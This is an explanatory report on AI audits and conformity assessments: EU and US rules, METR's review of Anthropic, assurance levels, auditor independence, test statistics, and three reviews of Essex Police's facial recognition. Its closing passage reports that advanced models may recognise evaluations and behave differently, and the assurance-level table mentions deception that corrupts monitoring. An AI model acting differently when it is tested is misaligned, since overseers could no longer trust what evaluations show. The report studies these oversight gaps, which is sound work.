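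The auditor checks whether the platform meets a long list of duties. Several concern recommender systems, the software that decides which posts or videos each user sees. The platform must explain the main factors behind its recommendations and offer at least one version that doesn't rely on profiling the user. It must also assess and reduce the serious risks its service creates for society, such as the spread of illegal content. For a video platform, the auditor might check whether the non-profiling option ignores a user's viewing history, and whether the company has studied how its recommendations affect children.

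For each duty, the auditor has to reach reasonable assurance, a high but not absolute level of confidence. The report then gives one of three opinions:

| Opinion | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Positive | The platform complied |
| Positive with comments | The platform complied, but the auditor recommends improvements |
| Negative | The platform did not comply |

Platforms published their first reports in late 2024. A platform receives a negative overall opinion if it fails a single duty, so one minor failure can lead to the same overall opinion as twenty serious ones. The separate conclusions on each duty are therefore much more informative.

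If the opinion isn't positive, the auditor recommends specific changes. The platform has a month to adopt a report on how it will carry them out. It can reject a recommendation, but it must give its reasons and describe any other steps it has taken to comply. This is stricter than New York's law, which doesn't require an employer to respond to a poor result.

#### Negative opinions and findings of breach

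A negative opinion is a private auditor's professional judgement and carries no penalty. Only the European Commission can decide that one of these platforms has breached its special duties. The Commission must first investigate and let the company respond. It can then fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, and the company can challenge the decision in court.

The Commission can use an audit as evidence, but it doesn't need to wait for one. It opened a case against X, formerly Twitter, in December 2023, almost a year before the first audit reports appeared. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million over its misleading blue checkmarks, its advertising archive and its restrictions on researchers' access to data. A positive audit opinion would not have protected X from the fine.

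Platforms choose and pay their own auditors. Hartmann and colleagues cite concerns that large companies could use their market power to influence auditors, a risk they call "audit capture". The Digital Services Act partly guards against this by letting approved researchers request data from the platforms and test some of the auditors' conclusions. The AI Act gives researchers no comparable access to high-risk systems.

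### The American state laws of 2026

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on safety frameworks, transparency and incident reporting for developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models. Illinois also requires an outside audit every year. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* describes laws that California and Virginia have passed about the auditors themselves. The group campaigns for such laws and advised legislators on some of them.

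| Law | What it does | Does it require developers to undergo an audit? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Requires a yearly independent audit of frontier developers | Yes |
| California SB 813 | Sets up working groups to write standards for auditors | No |
| California AB 1405 | Creates a state register and bars unregistered auditors | No |
| Virginia HB 797 | Orders a study of how to license auditors | No |

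None of these laws has yet produced a record of completed audits. Virginia's law produces only recommendations, and legislators may consider a licensing bill in early 2027. California's laws prepare a market for audits but do not require developers to buy one.

Illinois's law comes closest to making the voluntary reviews by groups such as METR compulsory. A frontier developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, update it every year, and publish a transparency report before releasing a new or substantially changed model. The law also sets rules for the auditor's access to the company and for keeping and publishing the audit's results. Those rules will matter a great deal, given how much Anthropic redacted from METR's November assessment.

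The Illinois auditors will also face a harder task than those in New York, who only have to calculate a few ratios. There is no agreed equivalent of the impact ratio for catastrophic risk. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is still very difficult to design tests that measure what assessors want them to, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most. An auditor could more easily check whether a developer followed its own published framework than whether the framework was good enough.

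New York's law lets anyone who meets its independence rules carry out a bias audit, no matter how little they know about statistics. California's register addresses this weakness, but how much it helps will depend on the standards for registration and on what the state counts as an audit. If the definition depends on what the service is called, an assessor could avoid registration by calling its work an evaluation.

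## How much evidence does each kind of review demand?

The strength of a review depends on what the reviewer is allowed to see, whether they test the system or only read about it, how independent they are, and how sure they must be of their conclusion. Whether a review is legally required is a poor guide to any of these. New York's compulsory bias audit can rely on a few counts of applicants, while METR studied months of Anthropic's internal data under a voluntary agreement.

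Suppose the CV-ranking tool marks down applicants who have a gap in their employment, and that this affects women more often than men. A reviewer who reads the maker's policies might learn that the maker requires a bias test every quarter. A reviewer who also interviews staff might learn that they skipped the last two tests. To find the fault, someone has to submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the gap, or compare the scores of many real applicants. If that person works for the maker, the company may never disclose the result.

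### Reasonable and limited assurance

Auditors in other industries state how sure they are by offering either reasonable or limited assurance. Reasonable assurance is the higher level and supports a direct opinion, for example that a platform complied with a rule. Limited assurance supports a weaker statement, typically that the auditor found no sign of a problem.

*Frontier AI Auditing* gives an example of a limited conclusion. After three weeks of testing, an auditor might write, "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". This conclusion's value depends on how hard the auditor looked, though a reader could easily take it to mean that the system is harmless.

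Audits of large platforms under the Digital Services Act must reach reasonable assurance, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out how. The auditor starts by estimating the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion, which has three parts:

- **Inherent risk** is the risk that the platform breaks the rule, given what it does and who uses it. A video app popular with children has a high inherent risk under the rules on protecting minors.
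- **Control risk** is the risk that the platform's own checks fail to prevent or correct a false or missing statement.
- **Detection risk** is the risk that the auditor doesn't notice such a statement.

The auditor has to do more work where the platform's own checks are weak. For a recommender system, this could mean examining its logs, analysing how its algorithms interact and testing it in a simulated environment.

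The platform must give the auditor access to all data needed for the audit, including personal data, and to its computer systems, test environments, staff and premises. It may not influence the auditor's choice of methods. According to the regulation's recitals, audits of algorithms should include tests. For instance, the auditor could recalculate the platform's accuracy figures or try to defeat its content filters.

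An explanatory text published by the Council of the EU equates reasonable assurance with "the highest level of rigor and depth". However, the auditor bases the criteria on the platform's own benchmarks, so the auditor can be very sure that a platform met an undemanding target. Suppose a platform aims to review reports of illegal posts within a week. An auditor who finds this target too lenient can say so, but if the auditor still considers the platform compliant by that benchmark, the conclusion is "positive with comments".

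Under both of the AI Act's assessment procedures, the provider or the notified body must decide whether the system meets the requirements, but the Act does not specify how confident the assessor must be.

### What a notified body can demand

A notified body's powers to obtain evidence are in the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the part of the AI Act that governs outside assessments. They become more intrusive as the body's doubts increase:

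| Evidence | When the notified body can obtain it |
|---|---|
| Technical documentation | In every assessment |
| Full training, validation and testing data sets | Where relevant, and only as far as its tasks require |
| More evidence or further tests from the provider | When it needs them for a proper assessment |
| Results of its own tests | When the provider's tests do not satisfy it |
| The trained model, including relevant parameters | When it has exhausted all other reasonable means, and gives reasons for its request |

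Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training and uses to produce its outputs. A provider may regard them as its most valuable trade secret, which helps explain why access to them is a last resort. EU law on intellectual property and trade secrets still applies when access is granted.

For the stadium's facial recognition system, the notified body would first read the provider's account of how it measured false matches. It could then check whether the test images included enough people with darker skin, and ask for further tests in poor light. If the new results still didn't convince it, it would have to test the system itself. It could ask for the trained model only if, after all these steps, it still couldn't tell whether the system complied.

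The notified body can also visit the premises where the provider designs, develops and tests its systems.

These are strong powers, especially over data. But the notified body has to run its own tests only if it is not satisfied with the provider's tests, so a body that trusts the provider's results could issue a certificate without running the system. Annex VII also sets no minimum number of tests.

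The 2026 amendments did not change these powers for biometric systems. As Jacobs and colleagues note, the powers over data sets, tests and the trained model already applied to AI in products such as medical devices. The amending regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), added for these products the power to visit premises. Nobody has had to use these powers for a compulsory assessment under the AI Act, because the duties for high-risk systems have not yet taken effect.

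### Reviews that rely on documents and interviews

Under internal control, the maker of the ranking tool has more access than any notified body, but it has to convince only itself. If it is satisfied with thin test results, no outsider will demand more before the tool goes on sale.

When the ICO audits a company by consent, it is independent but relies mostly on documents, interviews and demonstrations by staff, so it usually can't establish how biased a tool is unless the company has measured the bias and shares the result.

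Reviews of this kind are no more reliable than the company's records. Verma and colleagues report that many developers regard documentation as time-consuming and optional, partly because they work on several projects at once. Records of how a company collected and labelled its training data are often incomplete, particularly if it bought the data. An auditor may therefore find no record of a problem only because the records are poor.

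### Degrees of access

People who test AI systems distinguish three levels of technical access. With black-box access, they can submit inputs and see outputs. With white-box access, they can inspect everything inside the model, including its parameters. Grey-box access lies between the two and might include samples of training logs or some of the model's internal calculations.

Black-box access would be enough to find the fault in the ranking tool, since the auditor could submit the paired CVs and compare their scores. White-box access could help the auditor explain the fault and predict whether it affects other applicants, such as people who have changed careers.

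To answer some questions, an auditor needs a version of the system that the public never uses. For example, a chatbot may refuse to help with a cyberattack only because a filter blocks the request. To find out what would happen if the filter failed, the auditor has to test the model without it.

Companies worry that deep access will expose their trade secrets. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests methods from other fields, such as letting auditors work on the company's premises or on devices the company monitors. Auditors also need to keep their tests hidden from the company, which could otherwise train its model to pass them. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has tried a system that protects both sides with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

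*Frontier AI Auditing* also proposes that auditors should count unjustified refusals of access against a company, as financial auditors do. This would give companies a reason to limit their redactions.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in January 2026 for reviews of companies that build the most advanced models. Each level combines a degree of access with a length of time and a standard of proof:

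| Level | Typical length | What auditors examine | What could still escape them |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | One system, mostly through black-box access, and a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Key systems with grey-box access, incident records, some training data, and staff from several departments | Problems in areas they did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
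| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models with white-box access, and any decision or process | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Hardware, tamper-evident records and premises, with unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

At AAL-1, auditors mostly rely on the company's statements about what they can't see. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls this level the peak of current practice and acknowledges that some other industries would not consider it an audit. It recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

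At AAL-2, auditors repeat a sample of the company's own tests to check that staff ran them as described. They also check that the model they are examining is the one customers use. These steps can expose carelessness, such as publishing only the best results, but the auditors still assume that nobody is actively deceiving them.

AAL-3 and AAL-4 are meant to detect deception. An AAL-4 audit might include taking apart samples of computer hardware to look for tampering and rewarding employees who report secret training. These measures would be excessive for most purposes, but they might be necessary to verify an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

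The proposal estimates, with what it calls very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the two highest levels several million dollars a year. In January, it estimated that AAL-2 would become practical by mid-2026, and that AAL-3 and AAL-4 might follow in 2027 if investment began soon.

METR's November assessment of Anthropic doesn't fit any single level. It resembles AAL-2 in that it lasted about 11 weeks and drew on interviews and internal records. But METR couldn't try the unreleased models it was writing about, and even AAL-1 includes access to the system under review.

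The levels apply to whole companies because a favourable result for one system can mislead people about the rest. A developer might have strong safeguards on its public chatbot while its own engineers use a more capable model with fewer restrictions. Some contributors to the proposal work for organisations that carry out such reviews, including METR and Apollo Research. They know the practical difficulties well, but their organisations could benefit from greater demand for reviews.

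### Who may act as an auditor

Most rules on independence concern money and relationships. The *EU AI Act* (2024), which AGORA reproduces in its original text, requires a notified body to be independent of the provider and the provider's competitors, and bars it from consultancy work that could compromise its judgement. The body must also have enough staff with relevant knowledge of AI.

The European Commission has similar rules for auditors of large platforms. A firm that advised a platform on its internal controls, even just by running a one-off test of its content moderation, can't be treated as independent when it audits them. Auditing the platform's financial accounts does not disqualify a firm. Several firms can pool their expertise for an audit, but each has to be independent.

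The international standard ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements, including rules on impartiality, for bodies that certify organisations' AI management systems. These certificates cover how an organisation manages its AI, so they don't show that a particular system is accurate or fair.

### A proposal to grade independence

Auditors increasingly use AI themselves, and an auditor with no financial ties to a company might use the same AI model as the system under review. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, argued in September that independence should therefore have grades. Their proposal scores each audit from 0 to 3 on three questions:

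| Grade | Who controls the auditor? | What technology do the auditor and the system share? | Who could have altered the records unnoticed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system's own operators | The same model, safeguards and tools | Anyone, including the AI system itself |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | Some tools or safeguards, but not the same model version | The company or its technology supplier |
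| 2 | A separate organisation that the company pays | At most a cloud service | A supplier that invents records before it logs them |
| 3 | Someone whom a third party appoints and pays | No AI components | Only someone who defeats the secure hardware |

The lowest score becomes the overall grade:

$$\text{grade} = \min(\text{control},\ \text{technology},\ \text{records})$$

A regulator's auditor would score 3 for control. If that auditor used the same AI model as the company and relied on the system's own account of its actions, the other two scores would be 0. The grade would also be 0, because someone trying to cheat needs only one weakness. For example, even honest auditors can't detect a fault if someone has deleted every trace of it.

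Existing rules mostly address control. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that neither ISO/IEC 42006 nor New York's hiring law covers shared technology or altered records. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs automatically, but does not require those logs to be protected against tampering. An assessment that relied on ordinary logs would get a grade of 1 at most, no matter how independent the notified body was.

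Ghanem and Al-Bander give notified bodies a 3 for control. This seems too high, because most providers choose and pay their own notified body, which warrants a 2 under the proposal's own criteria.

#### Why shared technology matters

Suppose an AI system misses 10% of fraudulent invoices, and an AI auditor also misses 10%. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 1% of the fraud. But two similar models may be fooled by the same invoices. If $p$ is the share that each one misses and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is:

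$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

With a correlation of 0.44, this gives:

$$0.01 + 0.44 \times 0.09 \approx 0.05$$

The two would then miss five times as much fraud together as they would if their mistakes were unrelated. The correlation of 0.44 comes from an experiment in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided only about as much information as two independent judges would. Those judges rated text rather than auditing anything, so the correlation between real auditors could be quite different.

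A person who repeats a check by hand shares no AI components with the system, so this problem mainly affects audits that use AI.

#### Detection figures from a model

Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculated how many faults different audits would catch. They used a mathematical model with assumed values, not measurements of real audits.

In one modeled scenario, a company's internal team uses a second AI agent from the same model family and relies on the supplier's logs. This audit would find and report a predicted 5.9% of the faults it could in principle see. In another, an outside firm uses different technology and tamper-proof records, and catches at least 77.3% of the faults of each type.

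The 5.9% figure depends on assuming that the auditor shares 90% of its misses with the system and that an internal team reports 60% of what it finds. Other plausible values give results from 2% to 15.7%. The outside firm's figure falls from 77.3% to 45.8% under a more cautious assumption about its technology. The outside firm does better in every version, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

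The model also shows a weakness in the grading rule. An internal team with different technology and secure records gets a grade of 1 but catches at least 51.6% of every type of fault. An audit that scores 2 on all three questions gets a higher grade but catches as little as 45.8% of some types. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want auditors to publish all three scores.

Even a perfect score doesn't guarantee that the records are complete. In one cited monitoring project, 74 readings of web pages stopped at exactly the software's size limit. A digital signature on such a reading would prove that nobody had altered it, but the rest of the page would still be missing. One proposed remedy is for every important record to state what it covers and leaves out.

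### How many tests are enough?

Suppose an auditor runs 300 independent tests of the ranking tool and finds no failures. The true failure rate may still be above zero. If it were 1%, the chance of passing all 300 tests would be:

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$$

This is just under 5%, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 1%. If the tool makes a million decisions, a rate of 1% would mean 10,000 failures.

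In general, after $n$ tests without a failure, the upper limit at 95% confidence is about $3/n$:

| Tests without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Possible failures in a million decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | 100,000 |
| 300 | About 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | About 0.0001% | 1 |

If one test fails, the auditor would need about 470 tests instead of 300 to support a limit of 1%.

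The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use. If all 300 test CVs are neatly formatted and in fluent English, the 1% limit does not apply to applicants who upload scanned documents or write in a second language. The tests must also be independent, because 300 versions of the same CV with different names may provide little more information than one.

A large sample can also include too few cases from one group. If only 30 of the 300 CVs belong to applicants over 60, the tests show only that the failure rate for that group is below about 10%. The recitals to the EU's rules on platform audits call for auditors to justify their sample sizes and, where a system treats users differently, to sample suitably from each group or explain why the margin of error is acceptable.

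Testing alone quickly becomes impractical when failures are rare but catastrophic. Showing that a failure occurs no more than about once in a million uses would take three million tests without a failure. Auditors of systems that could fail this way therefore also need evidence about the design, the safeguards and how the company responds when something goes wrong.

### The reviews compared

| Review | What can the reviewer see? | Does the reviewer test the system? | How independent is the reviewer? | How sure must the conclusion be? |
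|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICO audit by consent | Documents, staff and demonstrations within an agreed scope | Rarely; it mainly checks procedures | A public regulator that charges no fee | No set level |
| New York bias audit | Data on selections or scores by group | It calculates ratios, usually from past decisions | No financial interest in the employer or the tool's maker, but the client pays | No set level |
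| Internal control under the AI Act | Everything the provider has | The provider relies on its own tests | Not independent | No set level |
| Notified body under Annex VII | Documents, data sets and premises; the trained model as a last resort | Only if the provider's tests do not satisfy it | Under state supervision, but the provider usually chooses and pays it | No set level |
| Digital Services Act audit | All necessary data, systems, staff and premises | Yes, for algorithms | Strict limits on other work, but the platform chooses and pays the auditor | Reasonable assurance |
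| METR's November assessment of Anthropic | Internal data and staff, but not the unreleased models | No; it analysed the company's records | No payment, but Anthropic could redact the report | No set level; METR stated its own uncertainty |
| AAL-1 review | One system and a few internal documents | Yes, mostly through black-box access | Must disclose conflicts of interest | Limited assurance |

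## What does each kind of review miss?

Reviewers can only find the kinds of fault they look for, so the same system can do well in one review and badly in another. Three teams reviewed Essex Police's live facial recognition. The ICO gave the force's data protection practice a fairly good rating. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, reported that the algorithm recognised 89% of the people it should have, while researchers at the University of Cambridge reported about 51%. These results can all be correct, because the three teams were answering different questions.

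### Three reviews of Essex's facial recognition

Since August 2024, Essex Police has parked vans with cameras in busy places. Software from Corsight, an Israeli company, compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist that averages about 2,000 images. The software scores each comparison and alerts an officer if the score reaches a threshold, which Essex has set at 55 out of 100. A lower threshold would find more people on the watchlist but cause more false alerts.

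#### The laboratory's test of recorded footage

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used video from five police deployments in London and Cardiff in 2022. During those deployments, 401 recruits walked past the cameras about ten times each in bright sunshine, having been told not to look down at their phones. The laboratory later ran the recordings through Corsight's algorithm. The watchlist contained a photograph of each recruit, taken to police custody standards on the day of the walk, and about 180,000 other images.

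At a threshold of 55, the algorithm recognised the recruits on 89% of their walks. The laboratory then removed the recruits from the watchlist, so that any alert would be false, and counted seven false alerts in almost 4,000 walks. Because false alerts become rarer as the watchlist gets shorter, the laboratory estimated a rate of 1 in 5,700 for a list of 18,000 images and 1 in 57,000 for a list of 1,800.

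The algorithm recognised Black men most often (94%) and white men least often (86%), but the difference was not statistically significant. The laboratory also found no significant difference between groups in false alerts, but this finding was based on only seven alerts, involving three people. The published rates imply that one Black woman accounted for five of them.

At a threshold of 50, the algorithm produced 21 false alerts, and the differences between groups were significant. Black women had the highest rate, and white recruits had no false alerts. The laboratory considered the algorithm inequitable at this threshold with a watchlist of 18,000 images. It considered it equitable with 1,800 images, because even Black women would then have fewer than one false alert per 1,000 walks, the limit police guidance suggests.

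#### The Cambridge study on the street

In February 2025, the Cambridge researchers sent 188 actors past police vans in Chelmsford while the cameras were running. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that, at a threshold of 55, the system recognised 50.7% of the people on the watchlist. It recognised men more often than women, and Black participants significantly more often than others. Detective Superintendent Stephen Jennings, who authorises the force's deployments, says the gap in recognition rates between Black and white people is about ten percentage points (Jennings (2026), in *Equality impact assessment*).

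This kind of bias affects people on the watchlist, because a Black suspect is more likely to be caught than a white one. False alerts affect people who are not on the list, whom the police may stop by mistake. Jennings reported that the Cambridge study had found no disparity in false alerts. But Wilding and Booth point out in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that four of the six people the system misidentified were Black, although Black people made up a quarter of the sample. The researchers considered this "unlikely to be due to chance alone". If everyone had been equally likely to be misidentified, at least four of the six would be Black only about 4% of the time. Six people are too few to settle the question, but the force's summary was more reassuring than the study.

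#### Why the true-match rates differ

Different test conditions probably explain much of the gap between the two rates. The laboratory had summer footage and good photographs from the same day, while the Cambridge team tested the whole system on a winter street. Even in the laboratory's footage, the rate varied from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% on another in Piccadilly Circus. The two teams may also have tested different versions of the software. The threshold does not explain the gap, because both rates are for a threshold of 55.

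The laboratory's figure is more useful for comparing algorithms, because the laboratory had tested the algorithm used by London's Metropolitan Police on the same footage. The Cambridge figure is a better guide to how many wanted people the vans would have found in Chelmsford. Essex's independent data ethics committee advised the force to ask both teams together why their results differed, according to ecda's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025).

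By February 2026 the force had scanned about 2.6 million faces and recorded 350 positive alerts and four false ones. It deletes unmatched faces within 0.4 seconds, so it can't tell from its own records whom the algorithm missed, as it had told the committee earlier (ecda, *Data Ethics Committee minutes*, 2025).

During one deployment in October 2024, the live system raised five alerts, one of them false. Staff then reran the recording at a threshold of 40 and got four more alerts, all for people who appeared to be on the watchlist. If those matches were right, the live system had found four wanted people and missed at least four. That is consistent with the Cambridge figure, although Jennings described the visual comparison as inconclusive.

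#### What the ICO examined

ICO's *Essex Police* (2026) confirms that the ICO audited Essex Police with the force's consent. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* dates the audit to November 2025, almost three months after the force last deployed live facial recognition, so the auditors could not watch the system in use. They gave the force "reasonable" assurance for live facial recognition and "high" assurance for searches of stored images.

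The ICO's rating for live use was of the force's procedures, not of the possible bias that had led the force to stop using the system. The procedures had worked in one important respect, because staff had reported the risks to a senior board, which monitored them. The ICO told the force to reduce the risks before using the system again, but did not measure them itself. In research that the ICO published at the same time, 53% of people named accuracy as a top factor in regulating police facial recognition, more than chose any other factor.

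| | ICO audit | Laboratory test | Cambridge study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | Does the force handle personal data properly? | How well does the algorithm work on standard footage? | How well does the system work on a street in Essex? |
| People tested | None | 401 | 188 |
| True-match rate at a threshold of 55 | Not measured | 89% | 50.7% |
| Were some ethnic groups recognised more often? | Not measured | No significant difference | Yes, Black participants |
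| False alerts | Not measured | Seven, involving three people | Six people misidentified |

#### Why the force paused, and what followed

Essex Police has given two reasons for the pause. Jennings reported that the force stopped deployments on 26 August 2025 after three false alerts in nine days. One came from a tiny, low-quality image that the system should have rejected. Another scored 55.19, barely above the threshold. The third involved a side-on photograph of a missing child and scored 75.46, so a slightly higher threshold would not have prevented it. Jennings also listed the pause among the force's responses to the Cambridge study. Essex Police's later *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) mentions only the study.

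Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*, which draws on an announcement by Corsight, reports that the force paused for the ICO's audit. This conflicts with the ICO's account that the force had already paused because of the risks it had identified, though both reasons may be true.

During the pause, the force raised the minimum image quality, and Corsight changed its algorithm to reduce the gap between groups. The force kept the threshold at 55, on the advice of the police's chief scientific adviser, and resumed deployments in April 2026. By Corsight's account, the next 22 deployments scanned 353,000 faces and led to 57 arrests with no false alerts. Those figures don't show how many wanted people the system missed, or whether it still recognises Black people more often. The force's later account describes no outside test of the changed algorithm.

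### What non-binding reviews leave out

When a reviewer and an organisation agree the scope of a review, they can leave out the question that matters most to the public. The ICO's audit of South Wales and Gwent police covered staff training, how long the forces kept personal information, and their data protection impact assessments, but did not focus on the facial recognition technology (Biometric Update's *ICO encouraged by UK police facial recognition compliance with data protection law*). A reader could easily mistake the audit for evidence that the cameras are accurate. Computer Weekly noted that the published summary gave the priority of each recommendation but did not describe the faults.

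#### Volunteers

Organisations that agree to a review may also be better than average. Suppose 30 out of 100 companies have a seriously unfair hiring tool. If half of the other 70 agree to an audit, but only a tenth of the 30 do, the auditor will see 38 companies, of which three have an unfair tool:

$$\frac{3}{35 + 3} \approx 8\%$$

The auditor would report a serious fault in 8% of companies, although the true figure is 30%. Even perfect audits would produce this error, because it comes from which companies took part.

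The ICO's audits may be less prone to it, because the ICO chooses whom to invite partly by risk. The two effects push in opposite directions, and nobody can tell from the results which is stronger, so the 107 recommendations to police forces, for example, can't be scaled up to a national estimate.

Voluntary testing can also make a careful organisation look worse than a careless one. The public knows about the possible bias in Essex Police's system because the force commissioned two studies and published the results. A force that never tested its system would have no such results to publish.

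#### Timing

A review describes a system at one time and under one set of conditions. Essex compiles a new watchlist for every deployment, and the National Physical Laboratory notes that the mix of people on a watchlist can affect which groups receive more false alerts. The laboratory's test used a watchlist with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white people. Essex doesn't normally record the ethnic mix of its watchlists, so it can't easily check whether the laboratory's result applies to a particular deployment.

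#### Policies and documents

A reviewer who checks documents may accept one that is complete but wrong. In an earlier equality assessment, Essex Police promised to use a threshold of at least 0.6 (60 on the scale used above) because this would make false alerts equally rare for all groups. Computer Weekly reported that the figure came from a test of a different company's algorithm, which Essex did not use. The force had also repeated Corsight's claims about its results in American government tests, but Computer Weekly reported that the agency that ran the tests had no information to support them.

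An auditor who only asked whether the force had assessed the risk of bias would have found a document on that subject. The auditor would have had to trace the figure to its source or test the system to find the error.

### What conformity assessment leaves out

A conformity assessment under the AI Act has fixed criteria, so a provider can't negotiate to have awkward questions left out. But the assessor judges the system against its "intended purpose", which the provider defines. That purpose includes the context and conditions of use that the provider describes in its instructions and marketing.

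The results from Essex suggest that a certified system could produce far more false alerts for Black women when it is used outside the conditions its provider declared. The provider of the stadium system might declare that it is for watchlists of up to 2,000 people at a threshold of 55, and pass. A stadium could then load 18,000 images and lower the threshold to 50, using the same software with the same certificate. The Act offers some protection, because providers must consider foreseeable misuse and deployers must follow the instructions. However, the notified body assesses the provider and has no duty to visit the stadium.

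Conformity assessment also misses any system that its provider wrongly classifies as not high-risk, unless an authority investigates. When a notified body carries out the assessment, the provider usually chooses that body and pays its fee.

#### The PIP breast implants

Nobody yet knows how well notified bodies will perform under the AI Act, but they have assessed medical devices for decades. Their best-known failure involved Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer of breast implants. PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, as its notified body. TÜV Rheinland approved a design that used medical-grade silicone, but PIP filled many implants with cheaper industrial silicone. The inspectors announced their visits, and PIP's staff hid the evidence before they arrived. French authorities uncovered the fraud in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women had received PIP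 implants.

One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV Rheinland in Germany. She argued that the inspectors would have discovered the fraud if they had looked at PIP's delivery notes and invoices. The German court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the law required of a notified body.

In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced inspections or to examine devices or the manufacturer's business records. But if a notified body had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court also held that notified bodies are there to protect patients, and said that national law governs when patients can claim compensation.

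Even after the Court of Justice had explained a notified body's duty, national courts disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland had fulfilled it. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim in June 2017 because it saw no sign that the company had reason for suspicion. In May 2021, the Paris Court of Appeal found the company negligent in a case that other women had brought.

The case concerned deliberate fraud under an older law, and it does not prove that the fee affected TÜV Rheinland's judgement. It is still relevant to AI because it shows that a certificate may rest on documents and announced visits, with no check of the product that customers receive. The provider of the stadium system could submit one model for assessment and later install a cheaper, less accurate one. A notified body with access to both could easily detect the change by checking whether the two software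 files are identical, but only if it thought to do so.

The EU tightened its rules after the scandal, and notified bodies must now make unannounced visits to manufacturers of medical devices at least once every five years. Annex VII of the AI Act requires periodic audits, but none of them has to be unannounced. A company that sells AI for reading brain scans will therefore face surprise visits under medical-device law, while the provider of the stadium system may never receive one.

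### Faults that both kinds of review can miss

#### Failures where components meet

A system can fail even when each of its parts passes its own test. The false alert in Essex in October 2024 happened because someone had uploaded a thumbnail of a wanted person instead of the original photograph. The algorithm worked correctly, but the image was too poor to use. The laboratory's test could not have revealed this problem, because all of its recruits had good photographs.

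After the incident, Corsight reconfigured the software to reject poor images, but this repair also failed. One of the false alerts in August 2025 came from an image of only 1.9 kilobytes, which the system should have rejected. Testing the upload process would have been more useful here than testing face matching again.

Davis and colleagues reviewed published work on what they call system integration audits, which examine such connections. They sort the connections into three types: between components, between a system and its surroundings, and between several systems. In Essex, the thumbnail passed from one component to another. If an officer misunderstood an alert, the fault would lie between the system and its surroundings. If several police forces shared a watchlist and one forgot to remove a name, the fault would lie between systems.

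The aircraft industry has audited these connections since the 1960s, yet two Boeing 737 MAX 8 aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Davis and colleagues attribute the crashes partly to control software that Boeing updated without adequate review, and partly to a lack of pilot training for the resulting errors. They say the industry's audits normally meet three conditions: the auditor is independent, the process follows a standard, and the tests cover the level at which the fault occurs, so evidence about the whole system has to come from testing all of it together.

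AI reviews rarely meet the last condition. Davis and colleagues cite a study which found that 57% of measures for responsible AI examine the model and only 3% examine the full system. Their own search found 58 documents on integration, of which 34.5% concern healthcare, 12.1% hiring and only 3.4% facial recognition. They searched in November 2024, so their sample leaves out the two years of work since.

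Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from interaction with people or other systems, but a provider can only test the connections it knows about before release. The maker of the CV-ranking tool can't test it with the recruitment software of every future customer. One employer's software might cut off long CVs after the second page, and the tool would then mark down experienced applicants whose qualifications were listed on later pages.

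#### Changes after release

Many AI products also depend on a model that another company controls. Davis and colleagues describe how Belo, an Argentine financial technology company, lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning, which disrupted service for more than 60 accounts. A review of Belo's own software would have found no fault. A supplier could also replace a model with a newer version that behaves slightly differently. If the ranking tool used that model, its scores could change suddenly even though the tool's maker had changed nothing.

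Even changes that improve a system make earlier results less reliable. After Corsight altered its algorithm to reduce bias, the figures of 89% and 51% described an older version. The AI Act requires a new assessment only after a substantial modification, and the ICO's follow-up checks whether an organisation has carried out its recommendations. Neither is designed to catch a series of small updates.

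#### Models that recognise a test

Every test relies on the system behaving the same way in use as it does when tested. That is a reasonable assumption for a face-matching algorithm, which processes an actor's face in a test exactly as it would a suspect's. It is less safe for the most advanced language models, which can reason about why someone has given them a task and may behave differently if they conclude it is a test.

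An alignment evaluation tests whether a model acts as its developers and users intend. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in such an evaluation.

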